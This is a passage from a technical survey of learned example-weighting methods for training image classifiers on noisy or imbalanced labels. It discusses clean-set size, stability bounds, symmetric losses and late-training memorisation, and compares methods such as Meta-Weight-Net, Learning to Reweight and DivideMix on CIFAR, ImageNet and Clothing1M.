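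The accelerated method's speed also makes larger datasets practical. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, an epoch took 16 minutes with this method, 12 with equal weights, and more than five hours with any of the three older methods. With 40% noise and 20,000 clean images, the Kullback–Leibler version raised accuracy from 57.66% to 65.86%.

The methods compare as follows:

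| Method | What produces the weight | What the weights are fitted to | Trusted data needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-paced learning | A threshold on the loss | The training loss, with a reward for including examples | None |
| MentorNet | A network with the loss, label and training progress as inputs | Marks for correct and wrong labels, or an existing rule | Marked examples, or none when imitating a rule |
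| Learning to reweight | A dot product of gradients, recomputed in each batch | The clean-set loss after a trial step | A clean set |
| Meta-Weight-Net | A network with the loss as its only input | The clean-set loss after a trial step | A clean set |
| Dynamic Importance Weighting | Kernel mean matching in each batch | The distribution of clean losses or features | A clean set from the target distribution |
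| Generalised importance weighting | Kernel mean matching, with ordinary training on clean examples outside the training support | The distribution of clean losses inside the training support | A clean set that includes the kinds missing from training |
| Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting | One gradient step per batch, from stored values | The distribution of clean losses, under a choice of divergences | A clean set from the target distribution |

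## What does the clean set contribute, and how large and accurate must it be?

Most of the methods in the table above need a clean set because the training data alone cannot show whether an unusual example is rare or mislabelled. For example, if some training images labelled "ambulance" show unmarked vans, a single trusted photograph of such a van, with its correct label, could show whether those labels are correct.

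A clean set thus adds information about which labels are right and how common each kind of example is in the target population, but only for the kinds it contains. If unmarked vans make up 5% of the target population, 15 random clean images have a 54% chance of including at least one such van, and 100 images have a 99.4% chance.

Getting the proportions right takes more images. In the earlier example of groups A and B, where the target was half and half, the correct weight for B was 5. If a random clean set of ten examples has only three from B, the matching weights are 3 for B and 0.78 for A. About a third of such sets are at least that uneven, in either direction. With 100 clean examples, B's share is typically off by only five percentage points, which puts its weight between 4.5 and 5.5. Anyone who knows the groups can avoid the problem by choosing a fixed number of clean examples from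 each.

### How many clean images are enough?

Ren and colleagues varied the size of the clean set on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the images switched to a single wrong label. Using only 15 clean images in total across all ten classes lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Beyond 100 images, accuracy stopped improving. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the clean images did much worse with 15 images but caught up at around 1,000.

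They suggest that the clean set acts more like a regulariser than like data for fitting the parameters. This is plausible, since 15 photographs are too few for a network to learn what ten kinds of object look like. But the clean images must also have helped to identify the wrong labels, since random weights did far worse with this kind of noise. This was fairly easy here, because all the wrong labels belonged to one class and the algorithm mostly had to give less weight to examples labelled with that class. Errors that differ from class to class would probably require more clean images.

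Zhang and Pfister (2021), in *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, repeated the size test with 40% uniform noise. They kept 45,000 training images fixed and drew the clean set from the other 5,000. Adding clean images again helped little, and adding too many lowered accuracy. With very few clean images, accuracy fell sharply, whereas Ren and colleagues had found a loss of only two points.

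A developer with 1,000 trusted images may therefore do as well by training on them directly as by using them to learn weights. They could fine-tune the model on these images, or hold them out and then retrain the last layer on them. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and learned weights could complement each other when the clean set is large.

### Clean images inside the training set

Ren and colleagues assume that the training set includes the clean set, and they recommend adding it if it doesn't, so that the model can also learn from those images. This gives clean images an advantage in the weight calculation. The dot product of a clean image's gradient with the clean-set gradient includes the squared length of the image's own gradient, divided by the number of clean images, and this term is never negative. With 15 clean images among 45,000 and batches of 100, only about one batch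 in 30 contains a clean image. With 1,000 clean images, the average batch contains about two.

The bigger drawback is that the clean set is no longer independent of the training data. The network can lower its clean-set loss by memorising the clean images, even if the example weights are poor, so a low clean-set loss is weak evidence of accuracy on new data. Ren and colleagues used another 5,000 images, with the same label noise as the training set, to monitor training.

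The clean set is also a small subsample of the training data, so the weights fit its sampling noise. Ren and colleagues say this is why learned weights did slightly worse than equal weights on correctly labelled data.

### Overfitting the clean set

Even an independent clean set can be too small for the number of weights. Bao and colleagues learned 2,000 weights using 200 clean images, so the optimiser could favour any training images that happened to help on those 200, even mislabelled ones. The algorithm updated the weights $T$ times, and after each update it retrained the model from the same starting point for $K$ steps. Test loss rose when both $K$ and $T$ were large. When both were very small, the algorithm underfitted even the clean set.

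Random search, which trains a model for each of many random weight settings and keeps the best, did not overfit. But it reached a clearly higher clean-set loss, and Bao and colleagues suspect that this is why its test loss was relatively poor. An L2 penalty on either the weights or the model's parameters reduced the overfitting in most cases. Penalising both was usually slightly worse than using only the better of the two penalties.

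To explain these results, Bao and colleagues use the notion of stability. An algorithm is $\beta$-stable if replacing one clean example changes its expected loss on any given example by at most $\beta$. The expected gap between the target risk and the clean-set loss is then also at most $\beta$, because a clean example differs from a new one only in that the algorithm has used it. For stochastic gradient descent on the weights, with a learning rate of at most $c/t$ at update $t$, they prove that

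$$\beta=\frac{2cL^2}{m}\left[\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\left(\frac{Ts}{2cL^2}\right)^{\kappa}-1\right)+1\right],\qquad \kappa=\frac{c(1-\frac1m)\gamma}{c(1-\frac1m)\gamma+1}.$$

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $m$ | Number of clean examples |
| $T$ | Number of weight updates |
| $s$ | Difference between the largest and smallest possible loss |
| $c$ | Scale of the learning rate for the weights, at most $s/(2L^2)$ |
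| $L$ | Limit on how fast the trained model's loss changes with the weights |
| $\gamma$ | Limit on how fast the gradient of that loss changes with the weights |
| $\kappa$ | Exponent between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the bound grows with $T$ |

At the largest permitted learning rate, the bound simplifies to $\frac{s}{m}\left[\frac{T^\kappa-1}{\kappa}+1\right]$. With $s=1$, $T=1{,}000$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the bound is 0.31 for 200 clean examples and 0.06 for 1,000. With $\kappa=0.9$ and 200 clean examples, it is 2.8, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

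$L$ can grow with the number of model steps, $K$, like $(1+\eta\gamma_\varphi)^K$, where $\eta$ is the model's learning rate and $\gamma_\varphi$ bounds the curvature of its training loss. If $\eta\gamma_\varphi=0.1$, this factor is 2.6 for 10 steps and nearly 14,000 for 100. The theorem applies only if the learning rate for the weights gets smaller as $L$ grows. The dependence on $K$ is much milder for convex training losses and disappears for strongly convex ones. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners don't usually shrink the learning rate as $1/t$.

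For random search over $T$ settings, the proven bound is $s\sqrt{\ln T/(2m)}$. This bound grows very slowly with $T$, but the number of tries random search needs grows exponentially with the number of weights.

Two features of the theorem limit its use for jointly learned weights. It takes the clean set to be independent of the training set, which excludes the set-up of Ren and colleagues. It also covers only algorithms that restart the model after each weight update, and most practical methods continue with the same model. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* gives the first bounds for continuous training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, prove tighter ones for runs with a low clean-set loss. Let $\delta$ be the root-mean-square distance that the final weights and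 model parameters move when one clean example changes, $\hat C$ the expected clean-set loss, and $b$ a limit on the curvature of the loss. The expected gap is then at most

$$\sqrt{2b\hat C}\;\delta+\frac{b}{2}\,\delta^2 .$$

The first term goes to zero as the clean-set loss does, but the second remains. A perfect fit to the clean set therefore guarantees little if the result depends heavily on individual clean examples.

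### One weight per example, or a shared rule?

A more traditional kind of bound counts the models that tuning could produce. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a guarantee of this kind, which grows with the logarithm of that number. The count must include every model the search could have reached, whether or not it did. The formula for random search can serve for a rough comparison, with the number of possible weight settings in place of $T$ and error rates in place of losses:

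| What is learned, for 50,000 training examples | Possible settings | Bound with 1,000 clean examples | Clean examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A loss threshold with 100 possible values | 100 | 0.05 | 230 |
| Meta-Weight-Net's 301 parameters, at 8 bits each | $2^{2{,}408}$ | 0.91 | 83,000 |
| One on-or-off weight per example | $2^{50{,}000}$ | 4.2 | 1.7 million |

The last two bounds are far too pessimistic to predict practical results, since methods have worked with ten clean images. The calculation also assumes that the weights stay fixed throughout a run, while methods that keep changing them can reach many more models. Still, by this calculation, a small weighting function needs only about a twentieth as many clean examples as separate weights do.

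That advice does not follow from the stability bound. The number of weights affects the bound only through $L$ and $\gamma$, and using separate weights can even make $L$ smaller. For a single training step on the average loss of $N$ examples, changing one example's weight barely changes the model, whereas changing a shared parameter can change all the weights at once. The resulting upper limit on $L$ is $\sqrt N$ times smaller for separate weights than for one shared parameter.

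The two bounds disagree because the stability bound limits how far the optimiser can go in $T$ small steps, while the counting bound allows for any setting the optimiser might reach. Separate weights may therefore be safe in a short run with a small learning rate, but a small weighting function gives some protection even in a long run.

A larger clean set also helps. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) finds that the usual 10% of the data is enough for tuning a few settings, but that tuning many requires a larger share. The model should then be retrained on all the data, because setting aside the larger share takes too many examples out of training. When the labels are unreliable, a larger clean set also requires checking more of them by hand.

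### Wrong labels in the clean set

Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, trained Meta-Weight-Net with 1,000 images whose labels were as noisy as the training set's. For these images, they tried both the usual cross-entropy loss and the mean absolute error, which sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label.

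| Data and label noise | Equal weights | Clean set, cross-entropy | Uncleaned set, cross-entropy | Uncleaned set, absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.07% | 90.35% | 88.80% | 90.80% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.11% | 70.39% | 62.95% | 70.76% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.92% | 63.29% | 55.75% | 63.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% to two other classes | 70.77% | 87.04% | 87.92% | 85.38% |
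| CIFAR-100, 40% to two other classes | 43.01% | 57.38% | 56.46% | 57.41% |

Uniform noise in the clean set lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, but did not lower it with the absolute error.

The reason is a symmetry. If the model gives the label a probability of $u_y$, the absolute error is $2(1-u_y)$. Summed over all $k$ possible labels, it is $2(k-1)$ whatever the model predicts. Suppose that noise replaces each label, with probability $\rho$, by one drawn uniformly from all $k$ classes. The expected gradient is then

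$$(1-\rho)\,\nabla\ell(y)+\frac{\rho}{k}\,\nabla\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ell(c)=(1-\rho)\,\nabla\ell(y),$$

because the sum is constant and has no gradient. Uniform noise therefore shortens the expected clean-set gradient without changing its direction. Cross-entropy lacks this symmetry. The shorter gradient is harder to estimate: at 40% noise, an uncleaned set needs at least $1/0.6^2\approx2.8$ times as many images for the same relative precision, if individual gradients vary as much as before.

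The proof doesn't cover label errors that go to one or two particular classes, and Ghosh and Lan leave open why the method still worked in that case. One likely reason is that Meta-Weight-Net only has to learn a curve that maps loss to weight. A thousand noisy labels may be enough to show that high losses usually mean wrong labels, but not enough to set 50,000 separate weights.

Their method also identified wrong labels better than Meta-Weight-Net with a clean set. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels moved to two other classes, it gave a correctly labelled image a higher weight than a mislabelled one 90% of the time, compared with 60% for Meta-Weight-Net. Yet the two methods had practically the same accuracy. Ghosh and Lan suggest that the better ranking had little effect on training because most of the weights were close together.

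The symmetric loss replaces trusted labels with an assumption about how label errors arise. It doesn't help correct class imbalance, since an uncleaned sample of the training set is as imbalanced as the rest.

### Building the set from the training data

Zhang and Pfister's method, Fast Sample Reweighting, also does without trusted labels. It scores each training example by how much its loss falls after a trial step, and keeps a moving average of the score. At the end of each epoch, the highest-scoring examples are chosen to stand in for a clean set, with equal numbers from each labelled class. Examples that the model has already learned get low scores, because their losses cannot fall much further. Mislabelled examples should also score low, because networks tend to learn them late.

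The method computes the weights from the last layer only. In one comparison, this added 47–87% overhead to ordinary training, while learning to reweight added 319–443%.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, it reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for learning to reweight with trusted images. However, the full method also replaces suspect labels with averaged predictions and trains on blended pairs of images. Without these additions, it matched learning to reweight only if the proxy set was large enough. When noise rose from 40% to 80%, many more wrong labels entered the proxy set, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.2% to 46.7%.

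The results on imbalanced data are less encouraging. They come from the method without relabelling or blending:

| Training on CIFAR-100 | 200:1 | 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 34.84% | 55.71% |
| Fast Sample Reweighting | 35.44% | 55.45% |
| Fast Sample Reweighting, switched on late in training | 36.74% | 55.60% |
| Meta-Weight-Net, with ten trusted images per class | 37.91% | 58.46% |

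The proxy set was balanced, so having the right proportions was evidently not enough. The scores would also be useless in a model that had fitted all its training data, because no loss could then fall any further. The method therefore depends on avoiding such interpolation. Zhang and Pfister consider interpolation unlikely in a well-regularised network and saw no sign of it in theirs.

### Which examples to choose

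If people can check only a few labels, it matters which examples they check. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, look for examples whose gradients have large dot products with those of the training data, so that the weights quickly move towards 0 or 1. To find these examples, they cluster the gradients and take the example nearest each cluster's centre. A person then labels the chosen examples.

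They illustrate this with points in four clusters, using training data with 60% of the labels flipped and a clean set of six points. According to the paper's text, test accuracy was 62.9% when the clean points were chosen at random and 87.1% when they were chosen by the proposed method. A caption gives 56.3% and 92.0% instead, but the gap is large either way. If the clusters are equally common, six random points miss at least one cluster 62% of the time, which may explain much of the gap. On real images, their selection method beat other strategies in most cases.

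Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, deliberately choose an unrepresentative validation set. They first train an ordinary classifier and compute each example's margin, which is the probability the classifier gives the example's label minus the highest probability it gives any other class. The examples with the lowest margins become the validation set. They then train a second model on the rest, using a network that takes each image as input and outputs its weight. In another version, a "splitter" network is trained in the same run as the model and learns to pick validation examples on which the reweighted model does badly.

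On ImageNet, with a pretrained vision transformer, the choice of validation set made a difference of almost two points:

| Validation set | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Easiest examples | 83.17% |
| Random examples | 83.87% |
| None (equal weights) | 84.11% |
| Chosen by the splitter | 84.94% |
| Hardest examples | 85.09% |

A biased validation set can thus make learned weights worse than no weights, as the easy examples did. Even a random validation set brought no gain on this dataset, though it brought modest gains on most of the others. The hard examples helped even though they were no longer available for training.

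Jain and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and unrestricted weights, their objective selects the part of the data where even the best model does worst and minimises the loss there. In a dataset with many wrong labels, that part would consist largely of mislabelled examples, and they report that choosing by margin is indeed not competitive under very heavy label noise. The splitter version still scored 73.97% on Clothing1M, compared with 73.12% for the best of the other reweighting methods.

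Jain and colleagues also used part of ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, as the validation set. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 49.1% on the remaining renditions, and from 75.65% to 76.14% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Adding renditions to the training set with equal weights gave 47.4% and 74.89%. The renditions were more useful as validation data for the weights than as ordinary training data, although the study did not compare this with fine-tuning on them.

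## Do weights learned during training keep their effect once the model fits the data?

Zhai and colleagues prove that reweighted training with changing weights reaches the ERM solution, but they assume that every example's weight settles at a value above zero. Learned weights often violate this assumption, because many methods are designed to push the weights of mislabelled examples to zero.

### What a weight of zero does

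If the weight on $x_2$ in the two-point example is exactly zero, every update is a multiple of $x_1$, so the parameters always have the form $(a,0,a)$. Fitting $x_1$, whose label is 1, requires $a=0.5$, so the model ends at $(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$. It predicts 0.5 for $x_2$ instead of −1, however long training lasts. With a weight of 0.01, it would eventually reach $(1,-1,0)$, which fits both examples.

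A weight that changes over time can lead to either outcome. Let $S$ be the learning rate times the weight on $x_2$, added up over all steps. If $x_1$ keeps a weight of 1 and the weight on $x_2$ is small and changes slowly, the model's final prediction for $x_2$ is close to

$$-1+1.5\,e^{-1.5S}.$$

If the weight stays at 0.01, $S$ grows without limit and the prediction goes to −1. The same happens, much more slowly, if the weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. If the weight shrinks so fast that $S$ never exceeds 1, the prediction never falls below about −0.67. A small weight may therefore not be enough to keep the model from fitting a wrong label.

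An example whose weight is zero from the start has no effect on training. The other examples determine the final model, and their weights still lose their effect if they settle above zero. This exception is useful for wrong labels, where the aim is to remove the example. It does not help with groups A and B, whose correct weights are 0.556 and 5, unless the method balances the groups by deleting most of A.

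The exception can apply to Learning to reweight, which sets a weight to exactly zero whenever the dot product is negative. It can't apply to Meta-Weight-Net, because its weight network ends in a sigmoid function, whose output can come close to zero but never reach it.

### How a clean set can remove wrong labels

In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger analyse a method that can reduce an example's weight to zero. Each training example has its own weight, which starts at 1/2 and carries over from step to step. As in learning to reweight, the algorithm takes a trial step on the weighted training loss and differentiates the resulting clean-set loss with respect to the weights. It then moves each weight by a gradient step of size $\alpha$, clips it to the range from 0 to 1, and updates the model with the new weights.

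The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Write $u_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ for the residual on training example $i$, and $u_j^v$ for the residual on clean example $j$. The gradient of a training loss is $u_i\nabla f(x_i)$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the chain rule therefore gives a change in weight $i$ of about

$$\alpha\eta\;u_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}K(x_i,x_j^v)\,u_j^v,\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

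This is the dot product from learning to reweight, written in terms of the example's residual, its similarity $K$ to each clean example, and the clean examples' residuals.

The analysis assumes a very wide network, so that $K$ barely changes during training. It also assumes that $K$ is above some $\gamma>0$ for two inputs of the same true class and below $-\gamma$ for inputs of different classes. The network's output starts at zero, so the first residuals are just the labels with their signs reversed. If $y_i^*$ is the true label of example $i$, the sum then works out as

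$$u_i\sum_j K(x_i,x_j^v)\,u_j^v=y_i\,y_i^*\sum_j\big|K(x_i,x_j^v)\big|.$$

The right-hand side is positive for every correct label and negative for every wrong one. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues prove that, with high probability, training then goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** The weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. This takes at most $1+1/(\alpha\eta\gamma m)$ steps.
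2. **Filtering.** The weights stay at 1 and 0, so the model trains on the correct labels alone and fits them ever more closely.
3. **Post-filtering.** The clean residuals have become so small that nothing guarantees that the wrong labels stay at zero.

The proof requires the weights to change faster than the model, so it sets $\alpha$ inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Lowering $\eta$ then slows the model but not the weights, which lets them separate right labels from wrong before the model memorises anything.

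### Why the signal fades

Suppose there are two clean examples, one from each class, with $K=0.5$ within a class and −0.5 between classes, and let $\alpha\eta=0.1$. Suppose also that the model's outputs for all examples are equally close to their true labels. The change in weight at each step, before the cut-off at 0 and 1, is then:

| Model's output, as a multiple of the true label | Clean residual (size) | Change for a wrong label | Change for a correct label |
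| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.019 | +0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.002 | +0.00001 |
| 1.01 (overshoot) | 0.01 | +0.002 | +0.00001 |

At the initial rate, a wrong label's weight falls from 1/2 to zero in five steps. By the third row, the model's prediction has moved far from the wrong label, nearly doubling the residual there. But the signal is 50 times weaker than at the start, because the clean residuals have shrunk by a factor of 100. If the model slightly overshoots the clean labels, the signal changes sign and the wrong label gains weight.

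A weak signal would still be enough if it were exact, because a weight at zero stays there as long as the signal is negative. But the formula has two errors, one from the size of the training step and one from the network's finite width $d$. These do not disappear with the clean residuals. According to the proof, the guarantee ends when

$$\gamma\sum_j|u_j^v|\;\lesssim\;\eta+d^{-1/4}.$$

A smaller learning rate and a wider network lower this threshold, but with diminishing returns. The clean residuals shrink at least exponentially during the filtering phase, so halving the threshold extends that phase by only a limited number of steps.

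The theorem does not prove that the filter fails after this point. If a wrong label regains some weight and the model begins to fit it, predictions for similar clean images may get worse, which would enlarge the clean residuals and push the weight back down. However, an overparameterised model can often fit a wrong label with little effect on its predictions for clean images, which makes this correction weak.

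Freezing the example weights when the clean-set loss levels off should avoid the problem, since training would then continue on the correct labels alone. Franceschi and colleagues did something similar in 2017, when they used learned weights only to select images for a new classifier.

### What the proof assumes

The assumption about similarities is very strong, because it implies that the sign of $\sum_j K(x_i,x_j^v)\,y_j^v$ is the true label of every training example. One could then label the whole training set correctly by comparing each image with the clean set, without training the network. The assumption is plausible for two kinds of handwritten digit, but much less so for CIFAR-10, where a network trained on 1,000 clean images alone was wrong more than half the time. The theorem explains how the weights use information already in the clean set, but it doesn't cover tasks in which the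 network must first learn useful features.

The requirement that similarities between classes be negative is easier to relax. Subtracting a constant $\mu$ from every similarity changes the sum in the weight update by $\mu\sum_j u_j^v$, which is close to zero if the positive and negative clean residuals nearly cancel. So it is enough that similarities within a class exceed some constant and those between classes fall below it. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues found that both conditions roughly held on handwritten digits.

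The proof also assumes that a clean example's residual keeps its sign once it has become small, a condition stated only in the paper's appendix. This rules out reversals like the one in the last row of the table. Without this assumption, the proof guarantees filtering only until the first clean residual gets small, not until all of them do. With cross-entropy, a predicted probability can't overshoot 1, so such reversals don't arise, but the signal still shrinks as the model fits the clean set.

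### Late training in practice

In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights went through the predicted phases. Late in training, the weights of the mislabelled images drifted slightly above zero and then changed slowly. This supports the proposed mechanism, but such a slight drift may not do much harm within a run of ordinary length. For example, the model in the two-point case took a very long time to fit $x_2$ at a weight of 0.01.

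Zhang, Holtz and colleagues also trained Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 2,000 clean images, and compared its accuracy at the best and last epochs. The label noise was either uniform or class-dependent. On CIFAR-10, for example, class-dependent noise meant that some trucks were labeled as cars, and some cat and dog labels were swapped.

| Data and label noise | Best epoch | Last epoch | Drop (points) |
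| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 91.2% | 85.8% | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 85.6% | 74.5% | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 88.6% | 77.8% | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 67.5% | 63.0% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 58.2% | 46.5% | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 53.4% | 45.3% | 8.1 |

Accuracy fell in every setting, and most where the noise was heavy. Learning the weights therefore did not make early stopping unnecessary here.

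Meta-Weight-Net's last-epoch results on CIFAR-10 can't be compared fairly with the higher figures the same paper gives for training with equal weights (87.0%, 78.2% and 85.0%), because only the equal-weight figures benefit from early stopping. Those figures are identical to the ones in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2021). As their appendix explains, Kim, Ko and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for validation and reported the accuracy of the model that did best on it.

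*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) gives both kinds of figure for equal weights, with the average of the last ten epochs as the final result:

| Data and label noise | Equal weights, best epoch | Equal weights, last ten epochs | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 86.8% | 82.7% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 79.4% | 57.9% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 85.0% | 72.3% | 77.8% |
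| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 62.0% | 61.8% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 46.7% | 37.3% | 46.5% |

By this comparison, Meta-Weight-Net still beats equal weights at the end of training, by 1 to 17 points. The comparison is rough because Li, Socher and Hoi used a smaller network and trained it for 300 epochs, long enough to memorise labels. Their uniform noise was also slightly milder, because a randomly drawn label could be the correct one. At a nominal 50% noise on CIFAR-10, about 45% of their labels were wrong, compared with 50% in the Meta-Weight-Net runs.

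The decline fits the theory of label memorisation, but it is not a good test of the three phases, because Meta-Weight-Net never removes a wrong label completely. In the curve that Shu and colleagues published for CIFAR-10, even the examples with the highest losses keep a substantial weight. With weights that large, the network will go on to fit the wrong labels even if the signal from the clean set never fades.

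### Replacing the residuals with features

To keep the signal from vanishing, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues propose a method called Feature-Based Reweighting, which leaves the residuals out of the weight update. It works as follows:

1. Take the features of each image from the network's second-to-last layer and subtract the average features of the clean set.
2. Measure the similarity between a training image and each clean image by the dot product of their features.
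3. Average these similarities for each class, and subtract the second-highest average from all of them, so that only the most similar class keeps a positive average.
4. Multiply each similarity by $\lambda_+$ if the two images have the same label and by $-\lambda_-$ if they don't, and add up the results.
5. Raise the example's weight if this score is positive, lower it if the score is negative, and keep it between 0 and 1.

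The published formula subtracts the score from the weight, which would give more weight to wrong labels. This must be a misprint, because the score is meant to be positive for correct labels and, according to the accompanying text, their weights rise.

The suggested default for $C$ classes is $\lambda_+=1$ and $\lambda_-=1/(C-1)$. With these values and a balanced clean set, the multipliers for each training image add up to zero, so subtracting a constant in step 3 makes no difference. The rule then becomes very simple. An example gains weight if it resembles the clean images with its own label more than it resembles the average clean image. (The step does matter if the values change during training, and the authors suggest adjusting them gradually.)

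This signal does not fade as the model fits the clean set, and computing it does not require differentiating through a trial step. It depends on the features staying well separated by class. If the weight of a mislabelled image reaches zero, training no longer pulls that image's features towards the wrong class, so the filter may help to preserve the separation it depends on.

Feature-Based Reweighting scored 92.3%, 87.0% and 90.6% in the three CIFAR-10 settings, in the order of the tables above, and 73.4%, 65.4% and 73.2% on CIFAR-100. A version that used the network's full gradients instead of its features scored within a point of these results in every setting. Feature-Based Reweighting beat Meta-Weight-Net's best epoch by one to two points on CIFAR-10 and by six to 20 on CIFAR-100. The best epoch is the appropriate comparison because, according to the paper, its evaluation follows that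 of Kim and colleagues, who select the model on validation data. The results therefore don't establish whether the new method also avoids a late decline in accuracy.

In a run on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the weights of most correctly labelled images rose during training and those of most mislabelled images fell. The final weights of the two groups were clearly separated. The method also did well on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with real mistakes by human annotators. It reached 85.6% accuracy on the noisiest CIFAR-10 version and 64.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.8% and 61.2% for the best competitors.

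Most of those competitors had no trusted labels, whereas Feature-Based Reweighting used 2,000. The CIFAR comparison also leaves out DivideMix, for which Li, Socher and Hoi report 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise and 94.6% with 50%. On Clothing1M, Feature-Based Reweighting scored 74.16%, slightly below the 74.30% that Kim and colleagues had measured for DivideMix in a similar test.

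DivideMix trains two networks, and each uses its losses to decide which labels the other should distrust. It discards the suspect labels but keeps the images as unlabelled data. Over 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, its accuracy ended only 0.2 to 0.4 points below its peak at 20% and 50% uniform noise, and 1.3 points below it with class-dependent noise. DivideMix also blends pairs of images, but blending alone doesn't explain this stability, because the accuracy of a network trained on blended images without the filter fell from 87.1% to 77.6% at 50% noise. Removing wrong labels can therefore have an effect that lasts through a long run, at least in combination with DivideMix's other techniques.

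Feature-Based Reweighting and DivideMix both address label memorisation. If all the labels were correct and only the group proportions were wrong, an ideal filter for wrong labels would give every example a weight of 1, which is ERM.

### Weights learned without a clean set

Xu and colleagues look at a case in which the weights can't reach zero. They train a weighting model $g$ together with the classifier by minimising a single objective, with no clean set:

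$$\min_{\psi,\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(\psi,x_i)\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \frac1M<g(\psi,x_i)<M.$$

Based on their theory for bounded weights, they conjecture that the classifier still converges to the maximum-margin solution and that the weights eventually become equal.

They tested this on small artificial datasets, with a linear classifier and with a network of five hidden units. The weight was 1 plus the sigmoid of a linear function of the input, so it always lay between 1 and 2. The correlation between the learned weights and the margins rose quickly at first, then declined slowly towards zero as the weights settled at a common value. This took much longer in the network, and the published plot shows only the early part.

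In Xu and colleagues' objective, lowering a weight reduces the weighted loss most where the example's loss is high. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weights of hard examples most, much as self-paced learning does. Xu and colleagues expected the opposite, that examples with small margins would get more weight early on, because this speeds up convergence to the maximum margin. Gradient descent also pushes every weight towards the minimum of 1, which could by itself explain why the weights become equal.

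Weights between 1 and 2 lose their influence as the margins grow, even if they never become equal. The experiment therefore illustrates the ordinary case, in which positive weights affect the speed of training but not the result. It is weak evidence about methods that use a clean set and can set weights to zero.

### Why did learning to reweight show no late decline?

Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy dropped, but Ren and colleagues found in 2018 that the accuracy of learning to reweight on CIFAR-10 with background flips held steady to the end of the run. They considered early stopping unnecessary for this method.

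A shorter run probably doesn't explain the steady accuracy in the 2018 experiment, because that run made about 180 passes through the data. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues last cut the learning rate at epoch 100, and Kim and colleagues, whose settings they follow, trained for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 in one set of experiments. The learning-rate schedule doesn't explain the steady accuracy either, because ordinary training in the 2018 experiment used the same schedule and its accuracy still fell.

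Normalising the weights could have helped for a while, because normalised weights don't get weaker as the clean-set gradient shrinks. They remain useful as long as the gradient's direction still separates right labels from wrong ones. But once the direction is mostly noise, about half of the wrong labels in a batch would get a positive weight, and normalisation would give them their full share of the update. Weights that carry over from step to step would instead rise from zero gradually. Normalisation may therefore postpone a decline, but it should also make it steeper.

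The tasks also differed in difficulty, because background flips, which all go to one class, are easier to find than uniform or class-dependent errors. The networks differed in size too. Ren and colleagues used a ResNet-32, which has about half a million parameters, while the Meta-Weight-Net runs used a ResNet-34, which has about 21 million. A larger network can fit both the clean set and the wrong labels sooner.

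The 400-epoch experiments by Fang and colleagues (2026) remove several of these differences by training every method on CIFAR-10 with the same 40% uniform noise. Learning to reweight scored about 13 points higher than Meta-Weight-Net. How a method computes its weights therefore seems to matter, and a plausible reason for the gap is that learning to reweight sets some weights to exactly zero.

But random weights did equally well in the same experiments. In Ren and colleagues' version, about half of the random weights in each batch are zero, and a different half each time, so the network rarely fits the same wrong label many times in a row. Much of the resistance to memorisation on CIFAR-10 may come from these fluctuations rather than from the clean set. In a linear model, such fluctuations only delay the fit, because the total weight on each example keeps growing. So even 400 epochs may have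 been too few for the decline to appear.

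## What goes wrong when weights and model are updated together?

Solving the bilevel problem exactly takes a full training run for every change of weights. If one run takes 50,000 steps and the weights need 1,000 updates, that comes to 50 million steps. Practical methods avoid most of this computation with two shortcuts. With a warm start, they continue training the current model after each change of weights instead of retraining it from scratch. With a short lookahead, they compute the hypergradient from a few training steps, often just one, as learning to reweight and Meta-Weight-Net do. Both shortcuts can lead to weights and models that an exact method would not find.

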